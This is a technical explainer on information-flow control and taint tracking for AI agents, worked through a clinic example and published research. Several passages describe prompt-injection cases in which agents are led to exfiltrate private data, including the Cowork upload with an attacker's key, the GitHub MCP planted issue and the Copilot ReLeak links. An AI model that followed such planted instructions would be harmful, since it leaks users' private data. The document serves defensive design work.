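An allowlist, the list of domains that software may contact, protects sensitive data only if outsiders cannot collect what the agent sends to those domains. Knowing who owns a domain is not enough to establish this. Microsoft's Teams and Bing each ran a service that would fetch an address on an attacker's server. Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as potentially leaking data.

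An outsider can also get data out through an allowed service by opening an account there. By default, Claude Cowork allows outgoing web traffic only to listed domains, including the one for Anthropic's developer service. As Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the security firm PromptArmor wrote a planted instruction that contained an attacker's key for that service. The agent used the key to upload the user's files, which the attacker could then retrieve. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* traces the problem to a known flaw in Claude's environment for running code. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

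The domain in this case belonged to Anthropic, so a check on the domain alone would always have passed. The software would also have needed to check whose key the request used. If the clinic puts a file-storage service on its list, the entry should cover only the clinic's own account.

An attacker needs even less effort when a site publishes what its users send. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with a version of the attack on coding assistants described earlier. The agent used the GitHub MCP server, which gives agents tools for reading and changing code repositories.

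When the user asked about open issues in a public repository, the agent followed the instructions in the planted issue and copied details from the user's private repositories into a public pull request (a proposed change). Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The account was set up for a demonstration, but the agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

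The server's code had no flaw that GitHub could repair. Both repositories were on the same website, so a restriction that treats a website as one unit would not have separated them. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This often has the same effect as the permitted-readers rule, since people who can see a change to a repository can usually read the rest of it, and it is easier to enforce because it needs no list of readers. However, it also prevents an agent from working across two private repositories with identical readers. The sample policy covers only repository tools, so an agent with email could still send the contents elsewhere. After exposure, the clinic should by default block writes to anything public.

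### Shared pages and internal records

Internal writes need restricting as well as outside communication. E works at the clinic, and putting a diagnosis on a page that E can open discloses it just as emailing it to E would. According to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells protection against this, and Bargury gives no count, but his claim is consistent with the pattern of leaks to colleagues in *CI-Work*.

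People Matters attributes part of the problem to outdated sharing settings and groups with too many members. These would also make the permitted-readers rule give wrong results. If an old setting lets the whole clinic open a page that A thinks is private, the software has to work out the audience from the real setting.

An internal write can also become an external one without further action by the agent. In the second ReLeak attack, Copilot put a link containing confidential data into a document and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing services. Microsoft's background services then fetched the link, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that this could happen after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced the attack with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Checking only who could open the document would not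 have caught the leak, so the software should also remove outside links from anything the agent saves after exposure.

OpenAI advises administrators not to enable write actions in an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor can't see the effect. This comes close to an audience test, but like Meta's suggestion about trusted recipients, it would still let the agent write to a page that E can see.

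OpenParallax's *Information Flow Control*, the documentation for an open-source agent, describes a simpler approach. The software looks up the data's sensitivity and the type of action in a table, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it for further review. For example, if a clinic's agent reads a patient intake form and tries to add a summary to a report, the strict settings block the action and the default settings send it to a person for approval. Neither setting distinguishes a report that only A and B may read from one open to the whole clinic, because the table doesn't record who may read the data.

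With sets of readers, the clinic can be more precise. The agent may add a note to the patient record, which only A, B and C can open, and update the page that A and B share. All five people can read the staff schedule, so the software should ask A before the agent adds an appointment to it.

### Running code

Code is harder to classify, because one program can send messages, fetch pages and change files without using any of the agent's other tools. NVIDIA explains that the agent's software can inspect a command before it runs, but can't see or control what happens once the command starts another program. It therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, since these then apply to every program however it started. Three of its controls are mandatory:

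- The system blocks network connections except to known-good locations. NVIDIA also advises sending name lookups only to trusted servers, because a program could hide data in the name it looks up.
- The system blocks changes to files outside the agent's working folder. One changed settings file could redirect sensitive data to an attacker's address.
- The agent may never change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval. These files can shape what it does later, and some contain code that runs outside the restricted environment.

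The third ReLeak attack is a reason to test such limits. In that attack, Copilot ran Python code that sent confidential data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft had documented that the environment blocked outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched the flaw in September 2026.

NVIDIA lets the agent read and write freely inside its working folder, apart from configuration files. That is reasonable if nobody else can open the folder, but if it synchronises with a shared drive, everyone who uses the drive can see whatever the agent saves. The clinic can let the agent run code after exposure as long as the code has no network connection and runs in a temporary folder that only the session can open.

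### Memory notes, logs and other agents

A note in a memory store has no immediate reader, but a later session might repeat it to E. Its audience is therefore everyone later sessions could write to. The clinic can allow the note if the store keeps the label {A, B, C} with it and applies the label whenever a session reads the note. Otherwise, the software should block the note.

The agent's software usually writes logs without an instruction from the model, so people may not think of them as writes. Their audience is everyone who can open them, which may include an outside company. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that HD Moore of the security company Dragos tested what happens to text sent to AI services. Between July and November 2026, he sent nearly two million requests containing fake but traceable secrets. Strangers obtained some of the secrets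 and tried to use them, in several cases within hours, and at least three companies that host models showed signs of a breach. Resellers of model access may have kept requests through routine logging. Someone also opened test links days after he sent them, although he had used a setting that was supposed to prevent storage.

This weakens the assumption that the model's host is a safe reader, though it doesn't show that most providers leak. The clinic can store the full text in its own logs if only A, B and C can open them. Otherwise it should record only the time, the tool and the label. That gives investigators less to work with than the complete, unalterable record that some security guidance recommends.

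A message to another agent can reach anyone that agent can write to. Suppose the clinic adds a purchasing agent that works for D. If the first agent could send it anything, it could get around its restrictions by asking the purchasing agent to send the email. NVIDIA describes attackers doing the same with tools, using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one. The label therefore has to be sent with the message, and the purchasing agent's software has to apply it. The purchasing agent could then no longer reply to D in that session, so it is better to send the request from a session that has never opened the patient record.

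### Defaults for the clinic's agent

The table covers a session that has read the staff schedule and the patient record. Some of the listed tools are not installed at the clinic. The last row matters because software often treats unfamiliar tools as harmless. OpenParallax, for example, always allows an action missing from its lists, so a newly added tool could send patient data anywhere until someone classifies it.

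| Action | Who can observe it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to A in plain text | A | Allow |
| Reply with images or links written by the model | Any server that the address reaches | Block |
| Email to B or C | The recipient | Allow |
| Email to D, E or an outside address | The recipient | Ask |
| Web search or live page request | The search company or the site's operator | Block |
| Stored copy of a web page | Whoever runs the store | Allow if they may read patient records |
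| Form on an outside website | The site's operator and anyone who can see the result | Ask before typing |
| Note in the patient record | A, B and C | Allow, without outside links |
| Page shared by A and B | A and B | Allow, without outside links |
| Entry in the staff schedule | All five staff members | Ask |
| Public code repository | Everyone | Block |
| Code with no network, in a temporary folder | Nobody outside the session | Allow |
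| Code with network access | Any server it can reach | Block |
| Memory note | Anyone whom later sessions can write to | Allow if the label stays with it, otherwise block |
| Log entry | Everyone who can open the log | Allow full text if only A, B and C can, otherwise omit the text |
| Message to another agent | Anyone whom that agent can write to | Allow if its software applies the label, otherwise block |
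| Tool that nobody has classified | Unknown | Block |

For the original errand, the agent needs A's approval twice, once to add the appointment to the schedule and once to email E. The software could show A both texts together, since they should contain the same appointment time and nothing else from the record.

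## Recording exposure during a session

The defaults above apply to sessions that have read the patient record, so the clinic's software needs a reliable way to identify those sessions. It uses an exposure record, which stores what a session has read and the resulting label. Taint tracking is the engineering term for carrying labels from data that was read to everything derived from it.

### The basic algorithm

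The simplest version keeps one label for the whole session. With sets of permitted readers, it works like this:

```
P ← everyone                     # lowest label: no restriction
record ← empty

for each tool call the model requests:
    audience ← everyone who could observe the call
    if audience is not within P, and nobody with authority approves:
        refuse the call
    otherwise:
        result ← run the call
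        P ← P ∩ R(result)        # join the result's label to the session's
        add an entry to the record
        give the result to the model
```

Every call goes through both the check and the update, because some calls, such as web searches, are both reads and writes. The software has to update P before it gives the result to the model. Otherwise, the model could request an email about the patient while the software was still using the old label.

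Costa and colleagues give a similar algorithm in which every message, including the user's, adds its label to the session's label. This matters if A pastes a lab result into the chat, which exposes the session even though the agent hasn't used a tool.

P alone is enough to decide whether to allow a write, but the full record has other uses. For the original errand, it might look like this:

| Time | Tool | Item | Readers of the item | P afterwards | Destination of derived data |
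|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Open schedule | Staff schedule | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | None |
| 09:03 | Open record | Patient record | A, B, C | A, B, C | None |
| 09:06 | Send email | Appointment time | A, B, C | A, B, C | E, approved by A |

If C leaves the clinic at noon, the software can look up the current readers of each item and recalculate P. If someone later finds that the email also mentioned chemotherapy, the last column shows who received it. Each entry should refer to the item by a neutral identifier and leave out its contents, since a title such as "oncology referral" would disclose something to anyone who can open the record.

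### Why the model must not keep the record

An easier approach would be to tell the model to remember what it has read and ask for consent before sharing it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a carefully written instruction of this kind. Whenever someone requested information, the model was to verify the sender's identity, then ask the person the data was about, then wait for that person's answer. Earlier attacks, such as claiming that consent had already been given, had extracted only 1.9–3.0% of the protected items.

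The researchers then tried attacks that did not look like requests. In one, the attacker created a shared page for joint work and asked the agent to fill in its section. The agent treated the task as collaboration and wrote down what it knew about a man's health without asking anyone. Across three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection, 43.8–75.6% of the protected items leaked despite the same instruction.

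Shim and colleagues conclude that a check fails when it depends on how the model interprets a conversation that the attacker can shape. A model that keeps its own exposure record has the same weakness, because it must first recognise that it has read something worth recording. FlowSeal, the alternative Shim and colleagues propose, puts the tracking and the check in software that intercepts every write or share call. In their tests, leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare a proposed message with the protected records, but that model does not see the conversation.

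The clinic should therefore store the exposure record where none of the agent's tools can change it. The agent's working folder is unsuitable because the agent could edit or delete files there. The labels need the same protection, because a planted instruction could otherwise cause the agent to reclassify the patient record as public.

### A label that can only rise

Microsoft's *DLP with Attribute Ratchets* is a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. DLP stands for data loss prevention, and a ratchet is a value that can move in only one direction. The tutorial gives each session a sensitivity level, which starts at "public" and can rise through "internal" and "confidential" to "restricted". A sample session goes as follows:

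1. The agent reads a public document, and the level stays at public.
2. The agent reads a confidential report. The software allows this and raises the level to confidential.
3. The agent tries to send an email. The software refuses, because the policy bans email at the two highest levels.
4. An attempt to set the level back to public returns "False", and the level stays at confidential.
5. The level can still rise, and a later step sets it to restricted.

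When the session ends, a separate reset function returns the level to public for the next user.

The refusal in step 4 protects against faulty software as well as planted instructions, because no ordinary update can lower the level during the session. But code has to raise the level explicitly. In the tutorial, the developer's own code does this after the read, and a real system would need a step that does it after each tool call. If a tool returned a patient record without a label, the level might never rise, so the clinic's software should give any unlabelled result the strictest label until someone classifies it.

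The sample policy would need changes before the clinic could use it. It blocks email by type, so after reading the patient record the agent could not even write to B. It also allows anything no rule forbids. After reading a confidential report, the agent can still export a file, because the rule against exporting applies only at the restricted level. The clinic could keep the one-way mechanism but replace the levels with P.

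The reset function clears the stored level but does not remove any text from a context window. Whether a reset is justified therefore depends on what has happened to the text, which a later section discusses.

### When to mark a session, and for how long

Two other products mark a session as exposed at different points. *Innocent until combined* (Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja) describes a policy for Omnigent, open-source agent software from Databricks. The policy marks a session as having read private data only if a tool returned some, so a search that finds no matching document leaves no mark. The mark lasts until the session ends. The policy blocks outgoing messages only if the session has also read untrusted content, the narrower trigger already discussed.

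By contrast, the security tool grith marks a session as soon as the agent touches a sensitive path, such as one containing ".ssh" or "credentials". According to grith's *Taint tracking*, the tool records which files the session touched, without reading their contents, and uses these records to score later outgoing calls. An empty credentials file therefore marks the session just as a full one would. The records expire after an hour.

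Omnigent's rule avoids some needless blocking, but an empty result can be informative. Suppose E has asked about a bill, and the agent searches the oncology referrals for the patient's name. If the search finds nothing, the agent learns that the patient has no referral on file and could tell E. The session would have no mark for private data, because no document came back. An error message can also be informative, since "access denied" may confirm that a file exists. The clinic's software should give an empty result or an error the label of the collection the agent searched.

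grith's rule would cover the empty search if the clinic had listed the referrals as a sensitive source. But the tool recognises sources by their paths, so a copy of a password file saved as "notes.txt" might leave no mark. This is a reason to attach labels to the data where possible and not rely on file names.

The one-hour limit is harder to defend. If the agent reads a cloud password at 9:00, the software sends the password to the model again with every request, including one at 10:05, after grith's entry has expired. An attacker could plant an instruction to wait until then. grith partly compensates by restricting the rest of the session if the agent touches the most sensitive paths, such as those of private keys. It doesn't do this for cloud credentials, because agents' tools often read their own credentials at start-up.

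grith treats an earlier read as one signal among many in a risk score, and for that purpose discarding old signals may be sensible. Its newer default settings go further in reducing false alarms. Starting a program such as "git push" now raises the score only if the command refers to the sensitive data. The documentation acknowledges that taint tracking would not catch a password that the model had summarised in prose, and leaves this to other filters.

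The clinic should mark the session when the agent tries to read patient records, as grith does, and keep the mark until the session ends, as Omnigent does.

### Keeping the record at a gateway

The record also has to be stored somewhere in the clinic's system. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) puts it in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The system, SAMOS, is for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's configuration lists only the gateway, so every MCP call has to pass through it. Neither the model nor the agent's software needs to change.

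SAMOS labels tools rather than individual items. Each tool has one confidentiality rating, high or low, for what it reads and another for where it writes. The gateway updates the session's confidentiality level after every call and checks the next call against it.

Ntousakis applies this to the GitHub attack described earlier, in which a planted issue in a public repository sends the agent to collect private information. Reading the public issue in the first call sets the session to low. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the call, so the private data never enters the context window.

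In this example, SAMOS blocks a read instead of a write. This stops the attack, but confidentiality alone would not require stopping an agent from reading something private after something public. Here the low rating also marks the session as one that may contain planted instructions. Under the same rule, the clinic's agent could not open a patient record after looking up the clinic's published opening hours. When a task needs both public and private material, Ntousakis suggests using a separate agent and session for the public material.

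Labelling tools is less work than labelling data, but one tool may open items that have different permitted readers. For example, GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests that the tool can return a label with each file, or the developer can split it into a public tool and a private one. The clinic needs the first option because its three items have three different sets of readers.

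A gateway controls only what passes through it. It would miss web searches that run on Anthropic's servers and the agent's reply to A, which is not a tool call. EchoLeak showed that an image address in a reply can carry data out, so the software that displays replies needs to check the same record.

### Label creep

The basic algorithm only ever tightens the label, so an agent can end up unable to do much in a long session. Researchers call this label creep. For example, once the clinic's agent has read all three items, it can't even tell D when a delivery will arrive.

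*AgentKernel* (2026) describes how one untrusted excerpt from the web can make most of an agent's memory unusable if everything saved from a session takes the session's worst label. The system therefore labels each saved item according to the parts of the session that support it. This works if the software identifies those parts correctly. An attacker might write text that obscures where a piece of information came from, giving the item too permissive a label, a risk that labelling the whole session avoids.

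Labels on individual messages raise the same difficulty. The software can keep {A, D} on the contract and {A, B, C} on the patient record, but both texts are in the context window when the model writes to D. To use the contract's label alone, the software must establish that the record did not influence the message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem.

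*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring a passage's influence by making small changes to the model's internal representation of it and observing how much the probabilities of possible outputs change. If they barely change, little information flows from the passage to the output. The software could then ignore flows below some threshold. That threshold would be hard to choose for the clinic, because a single "yes" carries very little information but may be exactly what E is not allowed to know.

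Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use influence differently. Their software looks for a smaller set of inputs that would produce a similarly useful response, then regenerates the response from those inputs and gives it only their labels. In tests with an agent, the resulting label was more permissive than the baseline, a label predicted by a model, in more than 85% of cases.

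That percentage measures how much less restrictive the labels became, not how often they were correct. The better argument for the method is that it regenerates the response. If the second request to the model leaves out the patient record, the model can't copy a diagnosis from it.

However, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *RTBAS* that searching for the smaller set takes 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six security levels. They also point out that the method labels a response but doesn't specify how the label should carry over into later tool calls.

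### Masking what the next step does not need

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, extends the idea to agents that use tools. Each message, or part of a message, has its own label. Before each step, the software does the following:

1. A screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The software joins their labels.
3. It masks everything with a label that the joined label doesn't cover.
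4. The model requests tool calls on the basis of what remains.
5. If the joined label doesn't permit a call, the software asks the user.
6. When a tool returns a result, the software joins the step's label to the result's own label and stores both with the result.

In the clinic, the screener might select the contract and the schedule for the message to D. The joined label would be {A, D}. The software would mask the patient record, because D may not read it, and could then allow the message.

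One version of the screener uses a second language model to identify which parts are relevant. The other runs a small open model over the conversation, measures how strongly each part affects the output, and passes the measurements to a trained classifier. On 37 invented tasks involving payments, flights and shopping, Zhong and colleagues compared both versions with asking the user about every call and with masking all private data.

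| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask when the task needed private data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Mask all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| Second model as screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Trained classifier as screener | 16.2% | 10.8% |

An error in the last column usually means the agent attempted the task without the data, not that the data leaked. If the screener wrongly leaves out a credit card number, the software masks it, and the agent can't complete the booking. If the screener selects too much, the label becomes too strict and the user gets an unnecessary question. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security.

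That claim is slightly too strong, because the screener reads the private text when it decides what to mask. If a diagnosis caused the screener to keep one message and hide another, the model's next action could depend on the diagnosis even though the model never received it. Much less information can leak this way than if the model could copy the text, but masking doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks.

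The exact labels were also less reliable than readers might infer from the table. The second model chose exactly the right categories of private data for about 70% of tool calls. The classifier did so for about 57%, almost the same as assuming that every call used every category.

RTBAS did better against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, it stopped every attack that broke its policy. But one attack succeeded because its text was labeled as trusted, which shows that finer tracking can't correct a wrong label at the source. In the benchmark's banking tasks, using the second model roughly doubled the cost and time. For the clinic, that would be worth the overhead in sessions that need several unrelated items, but shorter sessions are cheaper.

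### Errors by type of flow

Masking controls what the model receives. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes NeuroTaint, a system that examines a finished session and infers which reads affected which writes. It looks for exact copies, shared wording and similar meaning, in whole documents and in smaller pieces. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if it had read neutral text instead of the source. It also stores labels with saved notes, so it can follow data from one session to the next.

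To test it, they created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built. In the table, a "miss" is a real flow that a system overlooked, and a "false alarm" is a reported flow that did not exist.

| Scenario | Number | Kind of error | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
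|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text copied exactly or nearly so | 60 | Miss | 0 | 15 |
| Content paraphrased over several steps | 42 | Miss | 7 | 11 |
| Content spread over several fragments | 15 | Miss | 0 | 9 |
| Content influences the action without appearing in it | 40 | Miss | 3 | 23 |
| Content passes between sessions or agents | 30 | Miss | 2 | 25 |
| Source is trusted or has no label | 10 | Miss | 0 | 9 |
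| Borderline similarity of meaning | 3 | Miss | 1 | 0 |
| Source and action both occur, but are unrelated | 140 | False alarm | 1 | 94 |
| Clean session | 40 | False alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Action covers the same topic as the source | 14 | False alarm | 14 | 9 |
| Model could have known the content already | 6 | False alarm | 1 | 3 |

If the clinic used either system to decide which writes to allow, each miss could lead to a leak, and each false alarm could block a write needlessly. NeuroTaint runs only after the session, so even a correct result comes too late to prevent a disclosure. It could still help the clinic find past leaks in its logs.

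NeuroTaint made far fewer errors overall, but it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the action merely covered the same topic as the source. A clinic's messages are often about the same few topics, so NeuroTaint could have a much higher false alarm rate there than on the benchmark. It also missed a sixth of the cases with paraphrased content, which is more worrying because language models reword text all the time.

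The figures for FIDES need some caution, because 40 of its 92 misses may come from the way Cai and colleagues connected it to four of the 20 frameworks. FIDES flagged nothing in those four, yet a system that joins every label should flag any sensitive action that follows a labelled read in the same session, even if the model has paraphrased the text. FIDES's 94 false alarms on unrelated content are easier to explain, because a system that treats every earlier read as an influence will ordinarily raise them.

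TaintBench tracks untrusted content rather than secrets, and its main results come from agents running GPT-4.1 mini, an old and inexpensive model, so the rates may not apply to a clinic. They still suggest that the final decision to allow a write should not depend on a detector that looks for similar text. The clinic can base that decision on the session's label and use masking or a new session when the label is too strict.

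### Sub-agents and later tasks

FIDES missed 25 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. Cai and colleagues explain that labels disappear at the end of a session unless the software stores them with the data. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential forecast to memory, and three days later another session puts the figures in a report without any record of where they came from.

*SPA* (2026) addresses this by storing a label with each saved result and applying it when a later query retrieves the result. It also labels actions that depend on a condition. If an agent books a particular room only when the patient record mentions chemotherapy, the booking inherits the record's label even though it contains no medical information.

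Someone could still alter a stored label. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore includes the label in a digitally signed memory entry, so changing the label invalidates the signature. A valid signature does not show that the label was correct when the software wrote it.

Some agents hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context window. The label has to go with the instructions, as with any message to another agent, so the sub-agent should start with the same P. When the sub-agent returns its result, the first agent's software should apply the sub-agent's final label to the first agent's session.

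Sinha and colleagues treat a sub-agent's instructions as untrusted content, so Omnigent blocks the sub-agent from sending anything once it has read private data. That rule alone would not cover a sub-agent that receives the diagnosis in its instructions and reads nothing else.

### A lasting record of disclosures

Data can also return through an outside service. In an example from *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), an agent checks a user in for a flight and sends the airline a passport number. In a later task, the agent asks the airline for a confirmation, which may include that number. Unless the software has kept a record of the first task, it could treat the confirmation as harmless and let the agent forward it.

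The GAAP system keeps a permanent log of private data disclosed to outside parties. Each entry contains the private item, the party that received it, the time, and the tool call with its arguments. When a service returns a result, GAAP treats it as possibly containing anything the service has previously received. Developers can narrow this by specifying what a service never returns, such as a password. Before the agent passes the result to another party, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that party to have each item, and prompts the user if it has not recorded a decision.

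In one test, the user had earlier allowed the agent to put the file "secret_info.txt" into a remote database. The agent later had to read from the database and email the results to someone. GAAP found the earlier disclosure in its log and asked the user whether to share the file's contents with the recipient. The user might have forgotten that the file was in the database, and the agent had no way of knowing it was there.

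GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party. The model normally writes a program that refers to private data by name, without receiving the values. If the model needs to read a file before it can continue, GAAP asks the user for permission to share the file with the provider. The clinic's exposure record should likewise list the model's host as a destination as soon as the agent opens a patient record. If the staff later stop trusting the host, they can then see which data it has received.

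Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with three planted instructions, and it prevented every disclosure. When the planted instruction was to add a social security number to every tool call, an agent without protection leaked the number in 75% of the tasks. Using a second model as a judge reduced this to 15%. The judge missed every case where the instruction was to replace a phone number with the social security number, but only 10% of the tasks allowed that attack.

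The agent completed 76% of these tasks with GAAP and 81% without protection. The difference was larger on AgentDojo, where it completed 64.6% with GAAP and 80.1% without. GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times during the 20 tasks. It would have interrupted 58 times without its stored answers, so the number should fall as people repeat similar tasks. Even so, about two interruptions per task would tempt A to approve requests without reading them.

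The log covers only disclosures that pass through GAAP. If A uploads a referral to an insurer's website by hand, the log has no entry for it. So by default, GAAP also marks everything a service returns with the call that produced it. It can then still prompt A before the agent forwards the insurer's reply, but the prompt will be vaguer because GAAP can't name the referral.

GAAP's log contains the arguments of each call, so it accumulates private data and needs the same protection as the patient records. The log can also grow without limit. Stanley and colleagues suggest storing it more compactly and marking disclosures that are unimportant or have expired. The clinic should be careful about which disclosures it marks as expired, because an insurer may still return a diagnosis years after the agent sent it.

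## What may be released after exposure, and what it can reveal

The clinic's agent has to tell E about an appointment after reading a record that E is not allowed to see, so a rule that blocked every such message would prevent it from doing this task. Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification* that some systems would be useless if they could never release anything secret. Even a password check releases a little secret information, because a failed login shows that the guess was wrong.

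Blocking everything also stops work that needs no secrets. Shim and colleagues, who built FlowSeal, replaced its text check with one that rejected every message to an unapproved recipient. The agent then completed none of the harmless tasks, such as giving general advice to a relative, compared with 72.4% under the normal check. In that test, the people who could have approved recipients ignored every request. A strict rule therefore needs someone available to make exceptions.

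Such an exception is called declassification, an authorised decision to release information that the write restriction would otherwise block.

### Who may grant an exception

In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997), people can declassify only the data they own. Each label lists the owners of the original sources and the readers each owner allows. Someone may read the result only if every owner allows it, so the permitted readers are the intersection of the owners' lists, as with P, the session's permitted readers. All the owners have to agree to release something derived from several sources.

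Suppose A is responsible for patient records and D for supplier contracts. After the agent has read one of each, the label has two parts:

- For the patient record, A allows {A, B, C}.
- For the supplier contract, D allows {A, D}.

If A approves an email to E, E joins the first set but not the second, so the software blocks the email until D also approves it. If the agent has read only the record and the staff schedule, A's approval is enough, because E may already read the schedule.

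The software could not work this out from P alone, because P in this session is {A}, which doesn't show whose consent is missing. The exposure record already lists the readers of each item, so the clinic only needs to add each item's owner.

Myers and Liskov apply their rule to a medical study. A small program acting for the patients gives the researchers an abridged version of each medical history. The researchers pass this data to a statistics package from an outside supplier, which can read it but can't release it to anyone else. The result also draws on the supplier's private database, so at first only the supplier may read it. The supplier then releases it to the researchers, who publish it. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable if the study has so many patients that nobody could extract information about any one patient.

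The abridging program has authority over whole medical histories, but it does one small job that people can inspect. The clinic could give similar authority to a program that copies an appointment time from the schedule into a standard email, but it should not give it to the agent, whose behaviour nobody can verify by inspection.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

The ownership rule stops an outsider from releasing a record directly, but the outsider might still influence something with the authority to release it. If the agent could approve releases on A's behalf, an instruction planted in a web page could make the agent send E the diagnosis, and the log would show A's approval.

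Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, set a stricter condition. Declassification is robust if attackers can't affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who tampers with the system then learns no more than one who only watches it. They illustrate this with a short program:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
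```

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. An attacker who can change x decides whether the program releases z, and one who can get another secret copied into z decides what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

In the clinic, x is the reason for sending an email and z is its contents. Once the agent has opened a web page, the software must treat the agent's choice of recipient and its draft as untrusted, so neither can justify releasing anything.

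Applied strictly, this condition would prevent the clinic from answering some ordinary requests. If E asks for an appointment time and the clinic treats E's messages as untrusted, E's question could never cause the agent to send the answer. Myers and colleagues relax the condition with endorsement, an explicit step that treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted. A endorses the request by checking that it came from E and that E needs the time. A's approval should cover the exact recipient and text that A saw, since an attacker could regain control if the agent redrafted the email afterwards.

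### Limiting what an approval releases

A robust release can still be too broad. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. A policy that covers one of these can fail on another. For example, a shop might allow its software to log four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the full 16-digit number in four purchases.

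Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, give a more complete policy for a clinic that sends information to an insurer. It releases the patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes, and only under these conditions:

- The software uses the most recent version of the record.
- The record is marked as committed, which means it contains a doctor's firm diagnosis.
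- The software has already logged the patient, the record version, the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative.
- The bookkeeper and the representative both have valid credentials for their roles.

They also describe a way around such a policy. If it allows the release of one field, a program could copy another secret into that field and then release it. The clinic's agent could do the same by writing "chemotherapy" in a comment on the schedule and then sending E the whole entry. The clinic's rule should therefore allow the release of only the time of a confirmed appointment, from a field that can't hold free text.

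### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Even an email that contains only approved words can reveal something by being sent at all. Non-interference, the strictest common definition of confidentiality, rules this out. Write O(s, u) for everything an unauthorised person can observe when the secret is s and all other inputs are u. Non-interference requires that

O(s, u) = O(s′, u) for all s, s′ and u.

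If only the patient's diagnosis changed, E would have to see the same emails at the same times. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the same emails would have to be equally likely in both cases.

An engineer can sometimes prove that a conventional program's public output never uses a secret. When a model has a sensitive record in its context window, any word of its output might depend on that record. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* describes a similar difficulty in a system that keeps one label for a whole computation. Once a program in that system has read a secret, it can't write even the constant 42 to a public channel.

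To guarantee non-interference, the software would have to block the clinic's agent, for the rest of the session, from making any write that an unauthorised person could observe. The only exceptions would be messages whose text and sending time were fixed before the agent opened the record. Myers and colleagues consider non-interference too strong in practice, because real systems leak some sensitive information as part of their normal work.

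Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define a more practical condition, meant to capture what taint-tracking tools enforce. Explicit secrecy forbids a program to output a secret or a value computed from it, but it ignores what the program reveals by choosing one path over another. It accepts this program, in which h is secret:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
output l
```

Anyone who sees the output learns whether h is zero. Explicit secrecy permits this leak, but it also rejects some programs that satisfy non-interference. One such program outputs h when h is zero and outputs 0 otherwise. It always outputs 0, so it reveals nothing, but explicit secrecy rejects it because one of its paths outputs the secret directly.

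Explicit secrecy would allow the clinic's agent to send E the standard message "Please call the patient" if the record mentions chemotherapy and "No action needed" if it doesn't. Neither message contains anything from the record, but E could learn the diagnosis by seeing which one arrives. Explicit secrecy doesn't prevent any of these indirect leaks, whether through the choice of action, its timing or what the agent leaves out.

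The condition is also hard to apply to a language model. Schoepe and colleagues require the designer to separate a program's data from the part that controls what it does next. They observe that taint tracking means little for purely functional programming languages, where everything has to count as one or the other. A model that turns one text into another seems to present the same problem. In practice, the clinic can treat the free text in a tool call as data and the choice of tool or standard message as control, then calculate how much information those choices could carry.

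### How much a choice can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an observer can distinguish n possible actions, seeing which one the agent takes reveals at most log₂ n bits. A series of k such choices reveals at most k × log₂ n bits. Doing nothing counts as one of the actions if the observer would notice it.

| What the observer sees | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
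|---|---|---|
| One of two standard replies | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of eight entries the agent keeps or deletes | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 bits |
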